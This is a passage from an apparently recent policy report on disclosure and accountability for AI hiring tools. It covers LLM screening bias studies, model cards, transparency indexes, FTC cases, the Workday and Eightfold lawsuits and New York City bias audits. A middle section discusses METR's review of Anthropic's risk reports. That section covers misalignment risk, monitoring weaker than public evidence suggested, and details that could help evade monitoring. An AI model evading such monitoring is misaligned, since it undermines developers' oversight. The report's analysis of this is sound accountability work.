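Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested for race and gender gaps on a much larger scale. They gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications for real entry-level jobs at large American companies. The applications in each pair were identical except for the name, which was typical of either Black or white Americans. The models had to decide whether to offer each applicant a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose applicants with white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often, slightly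 more than the 1.6-point gap that an earlier field experiment had found among human recruiters at large companies. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. Most of the later models also favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to reduce bias overshot and have since moved closer to neutral. That fits the results for OpenAI's models, the latest of which showed no gap by race or gender. But the panel includes only one model from 2023, so it's weak evidence about 2023 models in general.

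Such a gap matters more under the four-fifths rule when fewer people pass. A gap of 3 percentage points gives an impact ratio of 0.94 if the model passes 50% of one group and 53% of the other, but only 0.77 if it passes 10% and 13%. Employers with many applicants per job are closer to the second case.

Llama 3.3 70B showed no significant racial gap in one of the two studies, and in the other it made no choice between equally qualified software engineers 96% of the time. A vendor could truthfully advertise both results. But when two candidates differed by one qualification, it picked the better one no more than half the time, mostly because it made no choice. Like the random tool, it looks fair partly because it often fails to distinguish good applicants from bad ones.

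Test results can change with the wording of the job advertisement. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) varied this wording for six freely downloadable models. Assertive wording lowered the scores of female candidates, and wording that hinted at exclusion lowered those of non-white candidates by much more. The experimenters told the models each candidate's demographic group outright and found that this label was the main cause, which may explain why the results seem to contradict those of Gao and colleagues. Few real résumés include such a label, so the finding is more worrying for systems that store demographic data with applications.

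The way an employer asks a model to assess applicants also affects the result. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 roles and asked for the verdict in six ways, including pass or fail, a numerical score, and a choice between two candidates. Numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass or fail did. When the models compared two candidates, the order of the résumés significantly changed which one they picked. Candidates' names, including Indian surnames associated with particular castes, made little or no difference. An audit that tested only names would therefore have found little or no bias and missed the disadvantage some applicants faced because of résumé order.

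The layout and phrasing of a résumé can have a similar effect. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) compared language models with two keyword-matching methods. The best language model was better than the keyword methods at identifying stronger candidates, but changes in presentation that left the applicant's competence the same reversed its decisions much more often. Those changes reversed only 4% to 5% of the keyword methods' decisions. The best model was Llama 3.1 8B, which had been among the weakest in Castleman and colleagues' study and had the largest racial gap in Gao and colleagues'. Whether a model ranks best in such a comparison depends heavily on which other models the researchers included.

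These studies all test a general model with the researchers' instructions, but a vendor of hiring software adds its own instructions, format and passing score. Roy and colleagues argue that one can judge only the complete system, and their own results support this. So a vendor that discloses its model gives readers some information, but they can't assume that its product behaves as the model did in these studies.

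### What reading can settle and what takes access

Readers can learn a good deal about a vendor's aims from its documents, including what a tool is for, what it takes in, what the vendor claims it predicts and how the vendor says it checks for bias. Sometimes this is enough to find a serious problem. For example, Humantic AI and Crystal both reported scores on a personality model called DiSC. According to the DiSC website, its scores are "not recommended for pre-employment screening", so an employer could have found a good reason for doubt by reading two websites. Omissions are also informative if the reader knows what should be there, as with the 13 vendor websites that had no information on validation.

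Other questions require access to the system, and different questions need different kinds:

| Question | What an outsider needs |
|---|---|
| Does the same person get the same score twice? | A subscription and some résumés |
| Does the software notice missing qualifications? | The same, plus pairs of résumés with a known answer |
| Does the code do what the vendor says? | The source code, and a way to confirm that customers get the same version |
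| Do groups pass at different rates in practice? | An employer's applicant records, with accurate data on groups |
| Do people with high scores do better work? | Scores linked to later job performance |

Most applicants can do none of these. An employer can do the first two for a few thousand dollars, and many vendors might agree to allow it in the contract if the employer asked before signing.

Accurate disclosures can also go out of date. The audit of pymetrics describes its code as of summer 2020. Humantic AI sometimes gave slightly different scores for the same file within minutes, possibly because it was learning from each new submission. If a vendor's product depends on another company's language model, the product may change without the vendor changing anything. Even an accurate disclosure therefore needs a date and a version number, and readers need a way to know whether that version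 is still in use.

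## Do the model cards and safety reports of general AI developers show more?

Many hiring tools now run on a language model that the vendor did not build. The vendor pays for access to a general model from a company such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, or downloads a free one, and adds its own instructions and scoring. An employer that wants to understand the product therefore depends on two sets of documents, the vendor's and the model developer's.

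Each company knows things the other doesn't. The developer knows what it trained the model on, how it tested it and which uses it advises against, while the vendor knows what instructions it gives the model, how it turns the answer into a score and, if it has checked, how high scorers later perform. A vendor may truthfully quote a developer's finding that a model showed no racial bias on a set of general questions, but the outside tests of résumé screening suggest that the finding may not hold for the vendor's product. Validity is especially likely to go untested, because the developer has no particular reason to find out whether its model can pick good call centre staff, and the vendor may assume that a model that can pass law exams can do so.

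### Model cards and system cards

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), which they presented at a conference in 2019. It is a short document that a developer writes to accompany a trained model. They wanted people choosing between models to be able to compare them on fairness as well as accuracy, and they had policymakers and regulators in mind as readers too. The card has nine sections, and *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) explains what several of them should contain. For a model that scores résumés, a card might look like this:

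| Section | Possible contents |
|---|---|
| Model details | Version, release date, licence, whom to contact |
| Intended use | Ranking applicants for call centre jobs, but not choosing whom to promote |
| Factors | Groups and conditions that could change the results, such as sex, age or file format |
| Metrics | How the developer measured performance |
| Evaluation data | Whose résumés it tested the model on |
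| Training data | Whose résumés the model learned from |
| Quantitative analyses | The results, separately for each group |
| Ethical considerations | Any sensitive data, the foreseeable risks, and what the developer did about them |
| Caveats and recommendations | Anything else users should know, such as groups missing from the test |

An outsider could use a card like this to answer several of the questions they need to ask about a validity claim. But the developer still chooses the metric. A developer that measures how often its model agrees with recruiters can fill in all nine sections properly without giving any evidence about job performance.

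Mitchell and colleagues illustrated the idea with two example cards, one for a model that detects smiles and one for a model that detects toxic comments. Each model does one narrow job. A general language model has thousands of uses, and its developer can't report results by group for each of them.

Developers of large language models now often publish a system card instead of a model card. It is a longer report that covers the model and the filters and other safeguards around it. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in 2023. The developer writes the card, usually for the launch, and describes what the model can do, how the company tested it for dangers such as helping someone build a weapon, and what the company did about the problems it found. System cards have no standard list of sections, and some companies call much the same document a model card. They often include tests for social bias,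 but these tend to use general questions, so an employer is unlikely to find selection rates for job applicants.

Model cards and safety reports may be least useful to job applicants. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) notes a concern that model cards suit practitioners and regulators better than the people a model affects. A rejected applicant usually doesn't know which model processed the résumé, so can't look up its card.

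### How much do developers fill in?

The largest study of model cards, *What's documented in AI?* (2024), is now mainly of historical interest. Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Most models with substantial downloads had a card, but some cards were much more informative than others. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least, although an employer would want to read about limitations and evaluation first.

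The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Adding the cards was moderately associated with higher weekly downloads afterwards. That suggests developers have some incentive to write a card, but it doesn't show that users can tell whether a card is accurate.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) checked 100 cards from the same website. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, computing needs and evaluation measures. About 60% listed uses the model is not suitable for, and only about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how to find out why the model gave a particular answer. The sample is small and deliberately varied, so these percentages can't show whether cards have improved since Liang and colleagues' study. About 40% of the cards listed no unsuitable uses, which matters for hiring because a warning like the one on the DiSC website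 would belong in that list.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Many of the best-known language models are not on Hugging Face, because their developers don't let anyone download them. The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers these developers too. (A foundation model is a general model that other products build on.) Researchers at Stanford and other universities started the index with *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) to measure how much developers disclose and to encourage them to disclose more.

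The index has 100 indicators, and a company gets a point for each one it satisfies. Each indicator has a definition, notes on what would satisfy it, and an example of a sufficient disclosure. The indicators fall into three groups: what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power; the model itself, including its capabilities, its risks and how the company tested them; and what happens after release, including usage policies and effects on society. In the 2025 edition, 12 indicators concern how the company acquired its data. For some of these, the company has to disclose its top five sources of a particular kind of data, such as licensed or public data.

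| Edition | Companies scored | Average | Highest | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Documents already public |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports the companies wrote for the index |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports from seven companies, the researchers' own search for six |

No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December.

The rise in 2024 came largely from asking developers for information directly. According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), the team contacted 19 developers and 14 sent reports. These companies each disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Some of it was easy to disclose, as when several companies clarified that they had not used human labour to create training data. Much of what companies had previously left out was evidently not a secret they cared about very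 much.

The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored four companies for the first time, and two of them, xAI and Midjourney, got 14 points each. The published figures imply that the other nine companies averaged about 49, so the four newcomers account for roughly half of the 17-point drop. Five companies from 2024 had also left the list. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team also made several indicators harder to satisfy "to ensure that disclosures provide useful information". Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost between two and six points, which could easily be due to the stricter criteria.

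Some companies did become more secretive, though. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Changes to the criteria probably don't fully explain the largest drops in score that Stanford University (2025) reported, from 60 to 31 for Meta and from 55 to 18 for Mistral.

Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. Usage and its effects matter most to job applicants. If developers don't publish how customers use their models, outsiders can't tell how many applicants a given model has screened.

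Wan and colleagues found that companies usually published test results but often explained too little for an outsider to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. A model trained on the test questions can score well by reproducing memorized answers, so hiring tools also need testing on data that was not used to train them.

Companies that sell mainly to businesses, such as IBM and Writer, scored considerably higher than those that sell to consumers. That fits the theory of unravelling, since business customers may ask harder questions and buy elsewhere, though 13 companies are too few to prove it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these five want to avoid a very low score but have little to gain from a high one. A hiring vendor is quite likely to use a model from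 one of them.

Letting people download a model doesn't guarantee good documentation either. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of downloadable models, averaged just 30. But outsiders can test such a model themselves, as researchers have done with Meta's Llama.

### Points for disclosure, whatever the answer

The index awards points for disclosure, so a developer that reports a large racial gap in its test results gets the same credit as one that reports no gap. The researchers also score the companies' disclosures without rerunning their tests. IBM's score of 95, the highest in the index's history, is therefore not evidence that IBM's models would choose better employees than xAI's.

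Wan and colleagues measure disclosure because they think other people need the information. They argue that researchers put a great deal of effort into measuring the capabilities and risks of AI models, but very little into measuring the companies whose decisions shape those models. They expect the index's results to help policymakers, journalists, customers and investors put pressure on those companies. In Bovens's terms, these people are possible forums, and the index helps with the first stage of accountability.

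This is a reasonable defence, and the approach is also practical, because people can agree more easily on whether a company named its data sources than on whether those sources were good. But buyers may mistake the score for a grade of quality. The score also partly reflects effort, since companies that prepared their own reports and discussed them with the researchers did considerably better. A developer with a large compliance department could earn many points without changing its model.

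### An outsider reads the private version

Outsiders can rarely compare a developer's public document with a fuller private one, but Anthropic's risk reports allow a partial comparison. In these reports, the company assesses whether its models could cause a catastrophe. It gives a fuller version to some outside reviewers, including METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models.

METR (2026) reviewed part of the February report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate. Part of that evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR considered the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied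 on the report alone, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version, so the review probably improved the document.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) contains much more than marketing. Its section on misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend, sets out eight claims, discusses their limitations, and has an appendix on how the company monitors its models' work inside Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" and admitted that some of its safeguards against biological weapons had not covered contractors' chats for eleven months. A company that cared only about its image would probably have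 left that out. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* credits the company with revealing much that it did not have to.

METR still reached a less comfortable view after seeing more. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A reader told only that METR agreed with Anthropic wouldn't know that this agreement may not last, since the next models will be more capable.

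The finding most relevant to other disclosures is that the reviewers judged Anthropic's monitoring to be weaker than the public evidence suggested, after reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. The public version could give too favorable an impression even if every sentence in it were accurate, because readers judge by the examples they see. A company can have good reasons for withholding such examples. For instance, details of what the monitoring missed might help someone evade it.

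Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They read more pages than the public did, but they didn't inspect the monitoring system. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its feedback, none of which affected their conclusions. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a reply to the criticism. The case shows that even a long and fairly candid public report can leave readers with too good an impression. But it covers one section of one report, from a company that let its critics publish, so it can't show how often other developers' summaries do the same.

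Two weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on much greater access. This time Anthropic did redact, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence its evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers still can't check the redacted evidence, but they know roughly what is missing, which they can't learn from most vendors' white papers.

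The investigation also found a true statement that could mislead. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. When a company reports only which side of a threshold it is on, readers can't tell how close it is.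 Similarly, a hiring vendor can truthfully report that its tool "meets the four-fifths rule" whether the impact ratio is 0.81 or 0.99.

Developers of general models have an excuse that hiring vendors lack. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that others could cleanly verify. By contrast, psychologists have had accepted methods for validating hiring tests for decades.

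## Who can hold a vendor to its public statements?

Even a full and honest validation report changes a vendor's behaviour only if somebody acts on it. In *Full Disclosure*, Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil (2007) compared disclosure policies on subjects such as food labels, toxic chemicals and company accounts, and described the successful ones as a cycle. A company reveals something, people understand it and change what they buy, and the company notices the lost sales and improves. The successful policies tended to give people information when they were already making a decision, and in a form that suited that decision.

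A reader can hold a vendor to its white paper only if they understand the paper, have a decision it could affect, and can impose some consequence on the vendor. Few readers of hiring vendors' documents meet all three conditions.

### Restaurant grades

Restaurant hygiene grades are the usual example of successful disclosure. In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a letter grade to display to customers. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that inspection scores rose by about 5%. Restaurants with an A took in about 5.7% more revenue, and those with a C about 1% less. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20%.

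The last figure has not held up well. Using better hospital data, Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader found in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019) that California's largest salmonella outbreak had hit the south of the state shortly before grading began. Illness then fell back across the region, including in counties that hadn't changed their grading. The illness data matter because inspection scores can rise simply because inspectors become more generous. In an earlier study, *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), Ho found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego got an A, so the grade didn't help diners choose between them.

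The criticism was aimed at the illness figures, so there is still reasonable evidence that diners responded to the grades. But diners had advantages that job applicants lack. A public inspector had checked the restaurant, anyone could understand the letter grade, and a diner who saw a C could eat next door. An applicant can avoid an employer's screening software only by not applying, and an employer with thousands of applicants won't notice one fewer.

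Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider doubt that disclosure helps most people even when they have a choice. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), they argue that people meet far too many disclosures to read them all, and that simpler wording rarely helps because the decisions themselves are complicated. Job applicants need work whatever is in the notices, and someone who applies for 100 jobs and spends 15 minutes on each employer's notice about its software will spend 25 hours reading.

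This is a strong objection to relying on applicants, but other people can use disclosures on their behalf. Fung, Graham and Weil count mortgage disclosure among the successes. Since 1990, American lenders have had to report the race, sex and income of people who apply for mortgages, and whether they got one. Few borrowers look at these figures, but community groups used them to oppose bank mergers, which regulators could delay if a bank had a poor lending record. Many researchers and campaigners are interested in hiring, but they have no comparable data and no similar way to put pressure on vendors.

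Investors can hold a vendor to its statements, though they may care about things other than how well its software works. In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, charged the founder of Joonko, a hiring start-up, with defrauding investors of at least $21 million. The alleged lies were about matters such as Joonko's customers and revenue, which investors can value without knowing whether the software chose good employees.

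### Employers as buyers

An employer can choose among vendors and withhold its money, so it could get much of the missing evidence by asking for it before signing. It could demand a validation study for a similar job, pass rates for each existing customer rather than one rate pooled across them, and a trial on its own past applicants. The contract could also require the vendor to disclose changes to the model, let an independent auditor test it, and pay part of the cost if an applicant sues.

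The employer should also get any important marketing claim written into the contract. Software contracts commonly include a clause stating that the written terms are the whole agreement, which makes it hard to sue later over a claim that appeared only in a brochure. A large employer can negotiate this, but a small one will probably have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

Employers may not want the evidence, though. Suppose an employer thinks there is a 30% chance that its tool has an unlawful gap in pass rates. Testing costs $50,000, and replacing a bad tool costs another $200,000. Losing a lawsuit costs $5 million, but only 2% of employers with a bad tool ever lose one. The expected costs are:

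test: $50,000 + 0.30 × $200,000 = $110,000

don't test: 0.30 × 0.02 × $5,000,000 = $30,000

These figures are invented, but they show why a well-advised employer might prefer not to test. Testing is cheaper only if the chance of losing a lawsuit over a bad tool exceeds about 7%. The worst position is to test, find a gap and keep the tool anyway, since the employer's own report may become evidence against it. Not knowing about a gap is no defence to a disparate impact claim, but it makes the claim harder for anyone to bring.

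### Deception under the FTC Act

No law requires a vendor to call its tool unbiased, but a vendor that does can face legal trouble under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive business practices. The FTC has to show that the claim was likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to the purchase, but not that the vendor meant to deceive anyone. The vendor must also have had a reasonable basis for any factual claim before making it, so making one without evidence can itself be a violation.

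The case closest to hiring software involves IntelliVision, which sold facial recognition software. The company advertised that its product had no gender or racial bias, was among the most accurate on the market, and was trained on millions of faces. In December 2024 the FTC alleged that the training images showed only about 100,000 people, plus software-made variants of those images. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that tests such software, had not ranked the company's algorithms among the top 100, and their error rates varied with people's sex and region of birth. The FTC's order bars IntelliVision from misrepresenting its software's accuracy or its performance across groups, and requires competent testing before the company makes such claims.

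Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's 2025 complaint, independent testing found it was 53% accurate on general text, little better than chance. Workado had said the underlying model was trained on a wide range of writing, including blog posts, but the model had been fine-tuned for academic text. The settlement required the company to stop making claims it couldn't support, keep the evidence for its claims, and email customers about the settlement.

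Neither company paid a fine. Breaking an FTC order can cost more than $50,000 per violation, but a vendor may face little beyond legal fees and embarrassment for a first false claim.

Both cases also relied on outside measurements. NIST had tested IntelliVision's algorithms, and somebody had run text through Workado's detector. No public body runs a similar test of whether hiring tools predict job performance. The FTC could instead demand the studies behind a phrase such as "highly valid", since the vendor is supposed to have them already. The Electronic Privacy Information Center complained to the FTC about HireVue in 2019, and the American Civil Liberties Union complained to it in 2024 that the consultancy Aon marketed its hiring tests as "bias free". The FTC doesn't seem to have brought a case over either complaint.

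The safest response for a vendor is to be vague. An investigator can check a factual claim such as "Our score correlates at 0.30 with first-year sales." Lawyers call a claim like "We are transforming hiring" puffery, and it needs no evidence because no reasonable customer would rely on it. Deception law therefore punishes vendors for publishing false numbers, but it can also discourage them from publishing true ones, especially if they aren't sure their results will hold for the next customer.

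However, a vendor can't always defend a claim by saying it was vague. In the IntelliVision case Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and soon afterwards the FTC's chair, wrote separately that unequal error rates don't necessarily amount to bias. But he thought that because the company hadn't defined the word, it had to support every reasonable meaning customers might give it. By that standard, a hiring vendor that advertises an "unbiased" assessment may need evidence about differential validity as well as pass rates.

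The FTC is now investigating developers of general AI models under the same powers. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, and CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC has announced no findings. Its subpoenas can reach internal records, so investigators can compare a company's public statements with what its staff knew. But a company that publishes a long risk report gives them many more statements to check than one that publishes nothing, so the inquiries could lead developers to write more carefully, publish less, or both.

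### *Mobley v. Workday*

Applicants can also sue. Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to companies that used its software. The court rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency. But according to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), it accepted that Workday could be the employers' "agent", because employers had plausibly handed it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates.

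Workday told the court that it doesn't recommend candidates, so nobody could have missed out on a recommendation. Judge Rita Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) quoted Workday's website, which advertised "equitable, AI- and ML-driven job recommendations". The phrase might refer to recommending jobs to people rather than candidates to employers, but at that stage the allegations only had to be plausible.

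The order let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 or over and invite them to join the age claim. The group could be very large, since Workday had said that about 1.1 billion applications were rejected through its system in the period, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights. More than 15,000 people have joined.

On 22 June 2026 Lin also allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law to proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that under this law Workday can be directly liable for its own part in screening, whether or not its customers are liable. The judge also let a claim proceed that the software screens out people with disabilities through indirect signs, such as gaps in employment. Workday said the claims are false and that it rigorously tests its products "to confirm our tools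 do not harm protected groups", according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

The plaintiffs have tried to see those tests. Discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand evidence from the other, should be much more revealing than a website. So far it has produced less than one might expect:

| What the plaintiffs wanted | Ruling | Reason |
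|---|---|---|
| Group membership data used to evaluate bias | Refused, May 2025 | Workday said it had none |
| Workday's bias-testing data | Refused, May 2026 | Lawyer–client confidentiality |
| Records of applicants to Workday's customers | Refused, May 2026 | Workday doesn't legally control them |
| Workday's reports to federal agencies on its own workforce | Granted, May 2026 | They bear on what it knew about possible disparities |

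Workday's 2025 answer, recorded by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), is puzzling given the company's claim of rigorous testing, because comparing groups requires some way of sorting people into them. Workday may have guessed applicants' groups or tested with invented applicants, or it may have read the request narrowly.

Under the 2026 ruling on confidentiality, a vendor can tell customers that it tests for bias and, if its lawyers ran the tests, keep the data from the people suing it. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Workday's lawyers had selected the test data and used the results to give legal advice. The plaintiffs argued that Workday had given up confidentiality by mentioning its bias testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet". The court disagreed, because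 a company can mention outside court that a test exists without having to reveal what the test found.

Maatman and colleagues advise companies to organise their testing in this way. But the protection has conditions. The court noted that Workday did its testing to get legal advice, not for business purposes, and had not submitted the data to a regulator. A law that required vendors to submit their test data would weaken the argument for secrecy.

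The plaintiffs have had trouble getting the applicant records from either Workday or the employers that use its software. Workday's standard contract gives each employer ownership of its own data (CDF Labor Law, 2026), so the court would not order Workday to hand it over. But some of the subpoenaed employers told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. The judge encouraged everyone involved to resolve the problem.

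This gap now helps Workday's defence. On 10 November 2026 the company asked the court to break up the age group and to refuse class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday argues there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the 15,000. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include it.

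Workday also says that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because most applicants for most jobs get a rejection or silence. The useful comparison would be how often older and younger applicants got each result, with the feature on and off. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

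The court has not yet considered validity, and will do so only if the plaintiffs first show a disparity. Even then, Workday may need less evidence to defend against the age claim than the race claim, because federal law lets an employer justify a practice by showing that it was based on a reasonable factor other than age.

### *Kistler v. Eightfold*

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik are suing Eightfold AI under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which doesn't require them to prove a disparity. The 1970 law is best known for letting people see and correct their credit reports, but it also covers reports on a person's character or "personal characteristics" that employers use in hiring. They argue in their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026) that Eightfold's score, which ranks applicants from 0 to 5 by "likelihood of success", is such a report.

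If they are right, an employer would have to tell applicants about the report in a separate document and get their permission. Before rejecting someone because of the report, the employer would have to provide a copy and allow time to dispute mistakes. Eightfold would have to reveal its sources on request and follow reasonable procedures to make the information as accurate as possible. Wilful violations cost $100 to $1,000 each, so one violation for each of a million applicants would cost at least $100 million, far more than an FTC order is likely to cost a vendor.

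Much of the complaint consists of Eightfold's own marketing, including its claim of "more than 1.5 billion global data points" and its list of public sources such as LinkedIn. It also quotes a statement that the score learns from real outcomes, "such as data indicating which candidates got interviews, offers, or hires". These outcomes are recruiters' decisions, not job performance, although readers could easily take "likelihood of success" to mean both.

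In court, Eightfold describes itself more modestly, as a software company that doesn't compile dossiers from third-party sources or sell reports, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026). This could be consistent with its marketing if Eightfold trains its model on public data but adds none to individual applicants' files. The plaintiffs allege that it does add such data. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency that helps enforce the Act, said the Act could cover algorithmic hiring scores, but Built In reports that it withdrew that guidance in 2025.

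The case began in a California state court, moved to federal court, and was still at the pleading stage in April, according to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). Both sides had filed their written arguments on Eightfold's motion to dismiss by July, but the court does not seem to have ruled by early December.

If the plaintiffs win, applicants would learn things that no vendor's website shows, such as which facts about them the software used and where it got them. They might not always get their scores, because the Act exempts "risk scores or predictors" from what a reporting company must disclose on request. Applicants might see their scores only in the copy of the report that an employer provides before rejecting them. They would also see only their own reports, so they could not learn pass rates from them. An applicant could correct a wrong job title,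 but would have no obvious way under the Act to find out whether even correct job titles predict how well people do the work.

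## What happened when New York City made employers publish bias audits?

New York City already makes some employers publish group pass rates, which an applicant can't get from a personal report. *Local Law 144 of 2021* was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules and began enforcing them on 5 July 2023.

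### What the law requires

The law covers software that gives a simple result, such as a score, a tag, a ranking or a recommendation, if a computer worked out at least some of the inputs or their weights. It applies only when the employer relies heavily on that result, which the DCWP's rule defines as using it alone, weighting it more than any other criterion, or using it to overrule a conclusion reached in other ways.

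The law doesn't apply if an employer gives equal weight to a software score, a recruiter's rating and a work sample, because the score has no more weight than either of the others. It covers the same software if the employer gives the score 40% of the weight and the others 30% each.

An employer that uses a covered tool has to:

1. Have an independent auditor check the tool no more than a year before using it. The auditor can't have helped build, sell or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either.
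2. Post a summary on the employment section of its website. This must give the date of the audit, the source of the data, each group's size, pass rate and impact ratio, and the number of people whose race or sex is unknown. It must also say when the employer began using the tool.
3. Tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use such a tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. A notice on the website is enough. It must explain how to ask for another selection process, but the employer need not offer one.
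4. Disclose what type of data the tool collects, where the data come from and how long the employer keeps them.

The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates impact ratios from selection rates in the usual way. For a tool that only scores people, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and calculates:

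scoring rate = share of the group that scored above the median

impact ratio = group's scoring rate ÷ highest group's scoring rate

The auditor does this by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Black women. The auditors of pymetrics had agreed to leave out these combinations.

The dividing line is the median, but few employers with many applicants will interview half of them. Suppose two groups are the same size, their scores follow bell curves with the same spread, and one group's average is a quarter of a standard deviation higher. Then 55% of the higher group and 45% of the lower one score above the median, and the audit reports a ratio of 0.82. If the employer interviews only the top 10%, it interviews about 12.2% of the higher group and 7.8% of the lower one, a ratio of 0.64, but the posted audit would still show 0.82.

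The audit should use records from real hiring. An employer may rely on an audit that uses other employers' records only if it has also given the auditor its own or has never used the tool. The rule sets no minimum share for the employer's own data. Pooling records from several employers can hide a gap between groups or create one. If there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor can use test data, and the summary must explain how the data were produced.

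The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool. It also requires no evidence of validity and no figures on age or disability.

### Reading an audit summary

The DCWP's rule includes two specimen audits, with made-up figures, that show what a compliant summary contains. One is for a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". These are its lines on sex and race, plus the highest and lowest of its larger combined groups:

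| Group | Applicants | Scored above the median | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 92 | 54.3% | 1.00 |
| Women | 76 | 44.7% | 0.82 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 28 | 64.2% | 1.00 |
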